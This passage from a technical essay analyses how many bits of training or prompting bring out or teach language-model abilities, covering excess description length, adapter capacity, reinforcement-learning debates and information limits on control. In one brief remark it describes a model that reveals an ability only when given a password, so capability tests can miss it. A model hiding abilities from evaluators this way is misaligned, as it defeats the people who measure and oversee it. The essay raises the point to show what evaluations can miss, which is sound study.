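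Some of the gains may also come from learning the answer format. In the general-knowledge task, an answer counted only if the model put it in a box, a mathematical notation. The mathematics adapter raised the guaranteed score on this task to 25.9 points above the base model's, despite being trained only on mathematics. The adapter may have improved the model's general reasoning, but it may also have taught the model to use the box. The database task likewise required the final query to be between specified markers, and training penalized malformed answers.

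### Parameters are not bits

The 3,984 numbers in Zhu and colleagues' programming adapter compress to 3,426 bits, less than one bit each, because more than 80% of them have the same value, close to zero. The 200 numbers for RoBERTa would take 6,400 bits at the usual 32 bits each, so the programming adapter has about twenty times as many parameters but takes up about half as many bits. However, Morris and colleagues found that, for updates of less than a kilobyte, storing each number in 32 bits gave better results than 16, even after allowing for the doubled size.

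It is also fairer to compare the 208 bits with the roughly 650 bits of the prompt than with the 4,358 bits for Olmo3-32B, which include a script.

TinyLoRA also relies on random matrices that the count leaves out. Zhu and colleagues count their own random matrices as zero bits because a random number generator produces them from one starting value, or seed, which they fixed in advance. This is legitimate as long as nobody chooses the seed by its results. If someone tried 1,024 seeds and kept the best, the choice would add ten bits. Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding, so they add four bits to specify which one they used.

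In principle, the decomposition of the weights adds nothing to the 26 bytes, since anyone who has the model can compute it. But the decomposition doesn't determine the sign of each pattern, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that different types of graphics card produce different signs. Between any two of the five types they compared, 7 to 15% of the signs differed. With the wrong signs, the same numbers change the model differently, so the 26 bytes alone may not reproduce the result on another machine. Recording the signs that matter would take one bit per matrix, or 196 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost as much as the message itself. A fixed rule for choosing the signs would avoid this but require a little more code.

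The decomposition matters more because it directs the update to the strongest patterns that pretraining left in each matrix. The random matrices contain no information about arithmetic, because they were drawn without reference to it, but the patterns they remix may contain a great deal. This is consistent with a low specification cost, which takes the model as given, but it does not mean that 13 numbers contain the ability to solve word problems.

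### The starting score

The size of the improvement is hard to establish because Morris and colleagues report two starting scores for the same model. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 76% of GSM8K problems in their main experiment, but 88.2% in their table of results on harder tests. Measured from the second figure, training the 13 numbers adds only 3.6 points, for a score of 91.8%. Much of the gain from 76% may therefore come from the prompt wording, the answer format or some other detail of the set-up.

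The same table shows larger gains on harder problems, which are more difficult to explain in this way. The score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500, and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. But Morris and colleagues did not measure the starting scores themselves. They took them from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues of reinforcement learning on base models. Kulkarni and colleagues have since measured both the base model and the Instruct version, always taking the most likely token:

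| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, in Morris and colleagues | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| Untrained base model, in Kulkarni and colleagues | 88.0 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| After training 13 numbers, in Morris and colleagues | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 |
| Untrained Instruct model, in Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7 | 75.4 | 50.0 |

The starting scores almost exactly match the base model's, and the scores after training are close to those of the Instruct model with no extra training. The most likely explanation is that the table compares a base model before training with an Instruct model after it. In that case, most of the apparent gain comes from Qwen's own post-training rather than the 13 numbers. This is an inference from the scores, which don't match closely on every test. On Minerva Math, the trained model scored 27.1%, while the Instruct model without extra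 training scored 41.2%. Morris and colleagues may instead have trained the base model, which would make the result more remarkable.

Kulkarni and colleagues' attempts to improve the Instruct model support the sceptical reading. Using reinforcement learning to train up to 16 numbers changed the model's GSM8K score by at most 0.1 points and slightly lowered its MATH-500 score. This was not an exact replication, because Kulkarni and colleagues trained on harder problems, made all the matrices share the same numbers and did not search for the best learning rate. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, whereas Morris and colleagues allowed 4,096 on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suspect that small updates work partly by making the model write longer solutions. The same doubt applies to the trend with model size, because a larger model that starts close to its peak needs hardly any update to reach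 95% of that peak.

Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which could explain why they respond to such small updates. The count of bits would still be correct, since the bits needed to bring out a memorized solution are also a specification cost. But they would have brought out something narrower than reasoning.

The best evidence that tiny updates can have large effects comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Kulkarni and colleagues used the same grader to score the model before and after training. An update of sixteen numbers, or 256 bits, raised its GSM8K score from 68.8% to 83.0% when the software always took the most likely token. The training problems came from a collection other than GSM8K. The model's MATH-500 score rose by only 4.1 points.

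An update of two numbers raised the GSM8K score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 41.5% to about 66%. Kulkarni and colleagues trace the advantage of training this model on its most likely tokens to a fault that appears only when those tokens are chosen, in which the untrained model gets stuck repeating itself. Such an update may be getting the model out of this loop, which can take very few bits and still add many correct answers because the model could already do the arithmetic.

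## What does it cost to teach a model something it cannot do?

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of its training, and comparing them shows what each stage added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took three checkpoints of Olmo3-7B: one with random weights, one from the end of pretraining and one after post-training. They searched for short programs that would make each checkpoint do well on the same tests.

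In this comparison, the random weights scored 1.1% on GSM8K and the pretrained weights scored 67.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check, such as a ban on commas, their best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%, respectively. The random network's IFEval score is little evidence that it can follow instructions, because even gibberish can avoid commas.

The 23.7 terabytes of training text between these two checkpoints, and the computation needed to learn from it, are the closest we have to a measured capability cost for grade-school arithmetic. They give only a very loose upper limit.

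Post-training raised the scores further, with SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rising from 58.4% to 82.8%. But it changed the length of the programs more. Before post-training, SmolLM3's score levelled off at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. Afterwards, making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits barely improved the score.

The figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits probably overstates how many bits are needed. It is about the size of SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program is probably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. Storing the training examples would take less than a thousandth as many bits. The figure of 10⁴ bits may be too low, because SmolLM3's post-training data, like Olmo3's, included practice problems for both tests.

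Even so, post-training seems to have moved information from the message into the model. After post-training on 180 gigabytes of data, Olmo3-7B could get close to its best GSM8K score with a message about 500 times shorter than before.

### How much a weight can hold

Most of the information in terabytes of training text cannot end up in the model, because the weights have no room for it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random token sequences. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can shorten the sequence's codelength only by storing it.

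*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 104 bits, it has stored the other 600. As the number of training sequences grows, the total stored rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

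Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the memory used for each weight from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The models in these capacity tests had at most about seven million weights. If Olmo3-7B can store as many bits per weight, its capacity is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. Its training text is about 7,500 times as large. Even if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, it would still be more than 700 times the model's capacity. Pretraining therefore has to discard nearly all the detail. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. After that, the models memorized less and learned more patterns that they could reuse.

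This also gives a better estimate of how much information a model can hold about any one task. Compressing Olmo3-7B's weights with zip gave a limit of 11 gigabytes, but the capacity measurements suggest the model can hold closer to three. The lower figure is an estimate, not a strict limit, because another training method might store more in the same weights.

The rate also depends on what the model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of the United States. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels. All these figures are far below the 16 bits a weight usually takes up on disk.

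Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, compared with 3.95 when they trained every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, a fairly large LoRA adapter has about 40 million numbers. At 2 bits each, it could hold 10 megabytes, which is plenty of room for new material.

Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a network with random weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per number, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained network of the same design, because the random network's output scores were too small for it to make a confident prediction. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per number, slightly more than the one on the pretrained network. The network had only 2.2 million weights, but the result suggests that the 1.1% on GSM8K was not due to a lack of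 storage space. An adapter on a random network can memorize arbitrary sequences, but that doesn't help it solve new word problems.

### Excess description length

To measure teaching, we need to count only the information that helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL) to do this. It builds on the exchange in which Alice sends Bob answers, or labels, and both train their identical copies of a model after each one. If Alice sends n labels,

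EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the codelength of the first label under the original model, ℓ₂ is the codelength of the second label after training on the first, and so on. L is the average codelength of a label for a new question after all training is over. Alice and Bob may train on the same examples many more times without adding to the total codelength, because Bob already has the labels.

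The sum in brackets is the number of bits Alice sends. The last term is the number of bits she would need to send n fresh labels if she and the receiver already had the final model. The difference is the amount of information the model gained from the labels that helps it predict new ones.

Suppose Alice sends four labels, once with a model in which the ability is latent and once with a model that lacks it. The numbers are made up:

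| | Latent ability (bits) | Absent ability (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First label | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second label | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Third label | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Fourth label | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Total sent | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| Final average on new questions (L) | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| EDL | 5.0 − 4 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 11.8 − 4 × 2.8 = 0.6 |

Both models give the first correct label a probability of one in eight, so a test before training could not distinguish them. After four labels, the model with the latent ability has absorbed 3 bits and improved a lot. Alice had to send more than twice as many bits with the other model, but it absorbed only 0.6 bits, because it still predicts new labels almost as badly as before.

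The model without the ability has the lower EDL because it has not reached the other model's performance. If it needs 1,000 examples to get down to 0.5 bits per example, and its codelength averages 1.5 bits per example along the way, its EDL is 1,500 − 500 = 1,000 bits, compared with 3 for the other model. When researchers say that elicitation takes less information than teaching, they are comparing models that end up equally good.

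EDL also grows differently with the number of examples in elicitation and in teaching. Once the latent ability has been elicited, each further label takes 0.5 bits to send, and the formula subtracts the same amount. Total EDL therefore stays at 3 bits, and EDL per example falls from 0.75 bits with four examples to 0.03 with a hundred. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation but to rise at first in teaching, because early examples become useful only when the model has seen enough others.

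### Random labels, coverage and format

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL counts, including one where the labels are random. If there are eight equally likely labels, no model can average below 3 bits on a new one. A thousand labels take 3,000 bits to send, and the formula subtracts 3,000 bits, so EDL is zero. It stays zero even if the model memorizes all thousand labels, as long as the model doesn't become overconfident about new ones. The capacity experiments do count this memorized information. The case also provides a check on real experiments, since EDL should collapse when someone shuffles the labels, and Donoway and colleagues report that it does.

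Another case concerns coverage. Imagine a model that has to learn the capitals of 100 invented countries. A question about a country it hasn't met costs 10 bits, and a question about one it has met costs nothing. Each example is about a country chosen at random. With K countries, Δ bits per country and n examples,

EDL ≈ K × Δ × [1 − (1 + u) × e^(−u)], where u = n/K

For K = 100 and Δ = 10, this gives:

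| Examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 264 | 2.6 |
| 180 | 537 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

EDL per example rises until there are about 1.8 examples per country, which indicates that the model is being taught something new. It then falls because most new examples repeat what the model already knows. Total EDL approaches 1,000 bits, as expected for 100 facts of 10 bits each.

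In the first row, the model knows almost ten capitals after ten examples, or nearly 100 bits of facts, but these add fewer than five bits to EDL because the same capitals seldom come up among the next ten questions. EDL therefore does not measure how much the model has stored. Donoway and colleagues make the same point about rare topics. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions improves the average by only π × Δ. If one question in a thousand were dangerous and a model learned to answer it, EDL would barely change, so a low EDL on a broad test is poor evidence of safety.

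Format learning can make the measurements misleading. Suppose the training answers all have the form "The answer is 12". The model initially gives the first three words low probability, but it learns them within a few examples. EDL per example may then fall, as it does in elicitation, before rising as the model begins to learn the arithmetic. Someone who stopped the experiment early could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

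### Ten bits from one label

Another case is meant to explain why one example can be enough to bring out a latent ability. A learner is choosing among m equally likely rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ m bits. Donoway and colleagues argue that this can happen even when the label is just yes or no, which has an entropy (average information) of at most one bit.

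The argument is right about a single lucky label and wrong about the average. Take 1,024 rules, of which exactly one predicts "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner knows the rule and has gained ten bits. But this happens only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the answer is "no", which eliminates one rule and is worth log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits. On average, the label provides

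(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

A question that splits the rules evenly is much more informative. Either answer eliminates 512 rules and gives exactly one bit of information, so ten such questions identify the rule. No yes-or-no question can do better, because the average information a label gives about the rule can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most one bit. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write that this average can be as large as log₂ m.

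One label can provide ten bits on average if there are enough possible labels, for instance if each of the 1,024 rules gives a different label. The formal version of the claim requires as many labels as rules, because it assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the same number of rules give each label.

The mistake does little to weaken their explanation of elicitation, because training examples for language models are usually pieces of text, which can easily carry ten bits, rather than yes-or-no answers. The number of options may also be small. Donoway and colleagues note that a model could reply to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "2 × 2" or by calling it a simple addition problem. Choosing among three equally likely kinds of reply takes only 1.6 bits.

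A teacher who already knows the rule could also pick the one question whose answer is "yes", and the learner would gain ten bits every time. The teacher's choice of question would then supply the information. The theorems about EDL don't cover this case, because they assume that the examples are sampled at random.

### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count* applied EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It controlled whether the model had relevant knowledge before the measurement started. Otherwise, the finding that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching could be circular, since a researcher might call a task elicitation simply because the model learned it quickly.

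Donoway and colleagues give figures from a companion study, which is very likely the same work. It covered Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on very simple stories. In one test, the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a task that used the skill. Teaching the skill first reduced that amount by a factor of 10 to 100, and EDL followed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching. This is better evidence than a comparison of two different tasks, where one might just be easier.

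The same study found that adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning once they had absorbed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with a million trained parameters, that is about 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and more than about a million for teaching.

Donoway and colleagues don't have a theory of where these thresholds come from. The teaching threshold is not far below the 2 to 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues found an adapter can store, so an adapter that has to learn something new may run out of capacity. In elicitation, an adapter falls behind while almost all of its capacity is still unused. This may be because the adapter can't express the change the task needs, as with TinyLoRA on Llama models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the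 number of trained parameters a model needs could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

EDL so far applies only to supervised training, in which the model is given the correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the closest thing to a measurement in bits comes from Tan and colleagues, who planted secrets in the training data of a small Qwen2.5 model. One question asked for a certain user's code, an arbitrary number that appeared nowhere else. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. During reinforcement learning, at most ten of the model's 1,536 answers were correct for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, and it never produced a correct eight-digit code.

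An arbitrary code is the clearest case of something a model has to be taught. Reinforcement learning and supervised training reached about the same accuracy on three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already. Reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits of information specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 bits for supervised training.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

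Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can add skills, as opposed to arbitrary facts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes this as the main evidence that training only makes existing abilities more reliable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, replaced a base model's token with the trained model's preferred one wherever the two disagreed, at about 4% of positions, and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 competition problems. Just starting every answer with "Alright" recovered 35%. But making the base model favour its own most likely answers gave no consistent gain on these problems, so simple sharpening can't fully explain the improvement. Other results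 suggest that reinforcement learning can add skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on separate functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine the functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on a symbol puzzle and set a length limit that ruled out solving the harder problems one step at a time. On the hardest ones, the model failed in all 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved some within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several steps into one. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern on logic circuits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to extend what a model can do, since a problem with no correct attempt gives no signal, but argues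 that a suitable sequence of problems can help. Qu argues that the answer depends on the model's starting point, which seems the most plausible view. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution, but improved a great deal after a little supervised practice at combining steps.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

The evidence for new skills relies heavily on base models' failures, which are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 0.3%. A solution with one chance in a million would almost certainly not appear in that many attempts, yet 20 bits would be enough to specify it. Qu makes the general point that sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The failures still matter in practice,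 because a solution that rare is of no use to someone who can make only a thousand attempts. But they don't show that training created the solution from nothing, and Abdulsalam and colleagues don't claim that it did. In their account, pretraining supplies the individual steps and short chains of them, and reinforcement learning builds these into complete procedures.

Testing the individual steps has a similar weakness. A model may fail a test of some step because the researcher divided the task wrongly, or because the model can do the step only in another context. Qu also considers the opposite case, in which a model solves the whole problem but fails the tests of its parts, and the tests are the first thing to doubt.

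EDL has the same problem, because it depends on the training method as well as the model. Suppose Alice and Bob repeat the first column of the earlier table with a much lower learning rate, so that the model changes less after each example. The four labels might now take 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 bits to encode. If they then go through the examples enough times to reach the same final average of 0.5 bits, EDL is 10.8 − 2.0 = 8.8 bits instead of 3.0. The model, the data and the final performance are the same, but the ability now appears to take almost three times as much information to bring out. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks.

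This makes a low EDL more informative than a high one. If a few bits of training produce a large and general improvement, the model must already have had most of what it needed. If training takes many bits or fails, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been poorly suited to bringing it out. For example, a model that shows an ability only when given a password could fail every test by someone who doesn't know the password, even though the password may be only a few dozen bits long.

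## What does a short message that works prove about its receiver?

When a short message makes an executor succeed, the executor must also have had some chance of succeeding with a message picked at random. Suppose the advisor can send any message of k bits, and the best one makes the executor succeed with probability p. There are 2^k such messages, so k coin flips produce the best one with probability 1/2^k. Even if every other message leads to failure,

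success with a random message ≥ p / 2^k

Advice of k bits can make success at most 2^k times as likely as it would be with random messages. This is true however the executor works and however capable the advisor is. The advisor can even tailor the message to each problem, because the bound applies to each problem separately.

An executor can therefore sometimes do without the advisor if it has a checker (some way to recognize success) and can try again after a failure. It generates random messages, acts on each as if the advisor had sent it, and stops when the checker accepts the result. If a k-bit message works with probability p, this takes at most 2^k/p tries on average. For a 10-bit message that works 90% of the time, that is 1,024/0.9 ≈ 1,138 tries, or 19 minutes at one per second. An executor that gets only one try, or can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, may still need the advisor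 for those ten bits.

The 13-number update to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 208 bits long, too long to find by blind guessing. There are about 4 × 10⁶² messages of that length, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10³⁶ times the age of the universe. Reinforcement learning found the update because it had feedback to guide its guesses. The model already solved most of the problems, so grading its attempts could show which small changes helped.

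In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a text prompt that makes a given model produce a given answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An executor may therefore respond to a short message that neither it nor anyone else can find in practice.

If the executor draws its random messages from a language model, a message with a codelength of k bits comes up with probability 1/2^k, so the same bound holds for text when length is measured as codelength. In the earlier made-up example, "Show your work" had a probability of 0.00125, so a model that sampled its own three-word prompts would produce it about once in 800 tries.

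The bound is almost useless for a 500-token message. Such a message takes about 1,400 bits, assuming four characters per token and the rate at which Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia. If the message always works, the bound guarantees only that a random message works with a probability of at least about 10⁻⁴²¹. Even an executor that can only follow written instructions could meet that condition, because the message has room for a complete method or for the answer itself, such as a prime factor several hundred digits long.

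### When many messages work

The bound assumes the worst case, in which only one message works. If a fraction f of all messages work, a random message succeeds with probability f, and the effective length of the advice is −log₂ f bits. For example, if a million of the roughly one billion 30-bit messages work, f is about 1/1,000 and the effective length is about 10 bits instead of 30.

Ordinary instructions probably have many working versions, since people can phrase them differently and put them in different places. Suppose a 20-bit phrase such as "answer in French" works anywhere in a 500-token message, whatever the other tokens are. The phrase can go in about 500 places, which reduces its effective cost by log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, to about 11 bits. If only one string works, as with a password, the effective cost equals the string's full length.

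The 208-bit update may also effectively need fewer bits, because small changes to its 13 numbers might not matter. If each number needed only five possible values, as in Zhu and colleagues' adapters, there would be 5¹³ ≈ 1.2 billion possible updates, and specifying one would take about 30 bits. This is speculative, and Morris and colleagues found that tiny updates worked better with more precise numbers, which is evidence against it.

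If a message works only some of the time, with probability p, and random messages work with average probability q, its effective cost is log₂(p/q). By the counting bound, this is at most k, the message's codelength. As with a model's failed attempts, sampling can't measure q when it is very small, and the codelength then gives only an upper bound on the effective cost.

### One message for many problems

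A two-bit message can let anyone correctly answer a multiple-choice question with four options, because the message can be the letter of the answer. Success then shows only that the receiver can copy a letter. The bound guarantees just a 25% chance of success without the advisor, the same as guessing.

A fixed message that works on many problems is much better evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated questions, each with a ten-bit answer, for a total of 10,000 bits. If an executor gets them all right after a single ten-bit message, the message can't have supplied more than a thousandth of that information, and the rest must have come from the executor.

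Yu and colleagues use a similar count to show a limit on text prompts. For any one question, a prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰² answers of twenty. However good the model is, ten-token prompts can select at most about one in 10⁵¹ of those answers. Which answers they can select depends on the probabilities the model already assigns.

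Yu and colleagues proved that a prompt's success on enough test questions carries over to new ones, as Zhu and colleagues did for small updates. By their formula, testing a ten-token prompt from that vocabulary on about 102,000 questions guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on new questions will differ by no more than ten percentage points. This estimate is very cautious, but they show that longer prompts do need more questions. A long enough prompt can work on every test question and fail on almost everything else, at least with a model designed to allow this.

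### Limits on control

The same logarithm gives a common measure of optimization, meaning how strongly a system steers towards a goal. If blind action would do as well only once in 2^b tries, the result represents b bits of optimization. Advice of k bits adds at most k bits of optimization.

Control theory has a result that looks very similar. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller can reduce a system's entropy, which is the average codelength of its state. A system that always ends in the same state has zero entropy. Their result is

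ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible for a controller that doesn't observe the system. The last term is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's action C. It is the average number of bits someone would learn about the initial state by seeing only the action. Each bit of mutual information therefore allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

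Their example is equivalent to a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails. The controller can leave the coin alone or turn it over. Without looking, it can't change the odds, so the entropy stays at one bit. If the controller looks and turns the coin over whenever tails is showing, the coin always ends on heads, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy.

A later and longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions, it does what a blind controller that always takes action c would do, but the system starts from a narrower range of states. The entropy can fall by at most ΔH_blind from there. Averaging over all the actions gives

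H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_blind

where X′ is the final state. The final entropy H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | C), because knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average. Subtracting both sides from the initial entropy H(X) then gives the result, since H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

This applies directly to an advisor who can see the system and an executor who can't. The executor's action can depend on the system's state only through the message, so k bits of advice provide at most k bits of mutual information between the state and the action. But low entropy doesn't guarantee success, because a system that always ends in the wrong state also has zero entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of costs.

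The slogan "one bit buys one bit" also depends on ΔH_blind being the best result from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks a five-bit string. If the player guesses it, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is chosen at random from the other 31 strings.

Suppose the computer picks one of two known strings with equal probability. A player who sees the choice always gets 00000, so the final entropy is zero. A blind player is right half the time, and the final entropy is about 3.5 bits. One bit of observation therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because ΔH_blind is the blind player's best case, which occurs when the computer always picks the same string and the entropy stays at zero. So ΔH_blind is zero, and the player who looks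 reduces the entropy from one bit to zero, the most the theorem allows.

### A 50-bit password

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked whether a similar limit holds for channel capacity, the most information a sender can get through a channel on average. In Wentworth's set-up, an agent receives a random goal and acts to bring it about. The amount of control is the number of bits an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome. The question is whether this number can rise by more than n if the agent observes n more bits about its environment.

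It can, as Wentworth's own counterexample shows. A channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password, which is random. Without the password, the sender has to guess. Each bit of the password that the sender knows doubles the chance of getting through:

| Password bits known | Chance of opening the channel | log₂ of that chance | Average bits sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
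| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | −50 | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,048,576 | −20 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | −10 | 977 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | −1 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Knowing the whole password multiplies the capacity by about 2⁵⁰ rather than adding 50 bits to it. Learning the last bit of the password adds half a million to the capacity.

The third column rises by exactly one for each bit known, so the password provides 50 bits of optimization towards opening the channel. This is the most the counting bound allows, since a 50-bit message can multiply the chance of success by at most 2⁵⁰. Once the channel is open, a million bits can pass through it. Whether to attribute those bits to the password is a separate dispute.

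Doubling is not a general limit for channel capacity either. In another of Wentworth's examples, the outcome is 1 if the agent's action differs from a hidden random bit and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the bit has no influence on the outcome, so the capacity is zero. Seeing the bit raises the capacity to one bit, an increase that no multiplicative limit would allow. But the chance of getting a desired outcome only doubles, from one half to one, which the counting bound allows for a single bit.

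Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't conflict with the password example. It concerns how predictable a system becomes, while Wentworth's question concerns how many outcomes the sender can choose between. The two also use different baselines, which matters more. Suppose the right password lets a controller set a million random bits to zero. A controller that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy, but so does a blind controller if the password never varies and the controller happens to use it. ΔH_blind includes this case, so it is at least a million bits, and the further 50 bits hardly matter. The counting bound is more useful here because it keeps the password random in both cases.

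### Selecting and building

Counting messages doesn't show whether a message selects an ability the executor already has or builds a new one. Several theorems address this question for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer's attention layers, each token takes a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that text placed in front of the input can't change the relative attention within the input. Suppose a layer gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but the first word still counts twice as much as the second. The prefix can only shrink the original weighted average and add its own contribution. This also applies to soft prompts, the trained numbers used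 in prompt tuning. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can't teach a model tasks that need new patterns of attention.

This argument applies to a single layer with fixed input. In a deep network, the prefix changes the first layer's output, so the relative attention weights in later layers can change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, so fixed attention patterns are probably not the main reason why such prefixes fall short of other training methods.

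*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a clearer example of a prompt that can only select. Its networks learned to predict the flips of coins with every possible bias. After a long prompt of 70% heads, an ideal predictor of this kind treats the next coin as one that lands heads 70% of the time. But suppose the coin is known to land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the right prediction for another head is about 80%, but the predictor without a prompt gives 11/12, or 92%. No prompt made of earlier flips fixes this permanently, because with enough further heads the prediction will still approach 100%. Soft prompts improved the networks' predictions but didn't overcome this limit. Changing the weights gave more flexibility.

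Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, proved that a fixed transformer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given the right prefix. This prefix is a list of real numbers, not text. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, notes that one attention head is enough, with a depth that grows in proportion to the length of the input. It adds that training may be unable to find such a prefix even when one exists.

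Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program of simple instructions, such as moving one cell to the left on a memory tape, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes down each step, so it can work out the state of the tape from its own output.

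The proof requires weights designed for this purpose, exact arithmetic, and as many written steps as the computation needs. It also replaces ordinary attention with a version that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. The transformer can't have memorized every function, because there are infinitely many, and the prompt can't list the answers to infinitely many inputs. So this message creates an ability by using the executor's skill at following instructions.

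Trained models can play a similar role. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found one prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of a simple universal computer correctly. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with a Llama 4 model and 1,857 rules. Nearly every rule replaces two symbols with one. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string, adds the result to the end, and moves forward one symbol. Repeating this can carry out any algorithm if the string can grow without limit.

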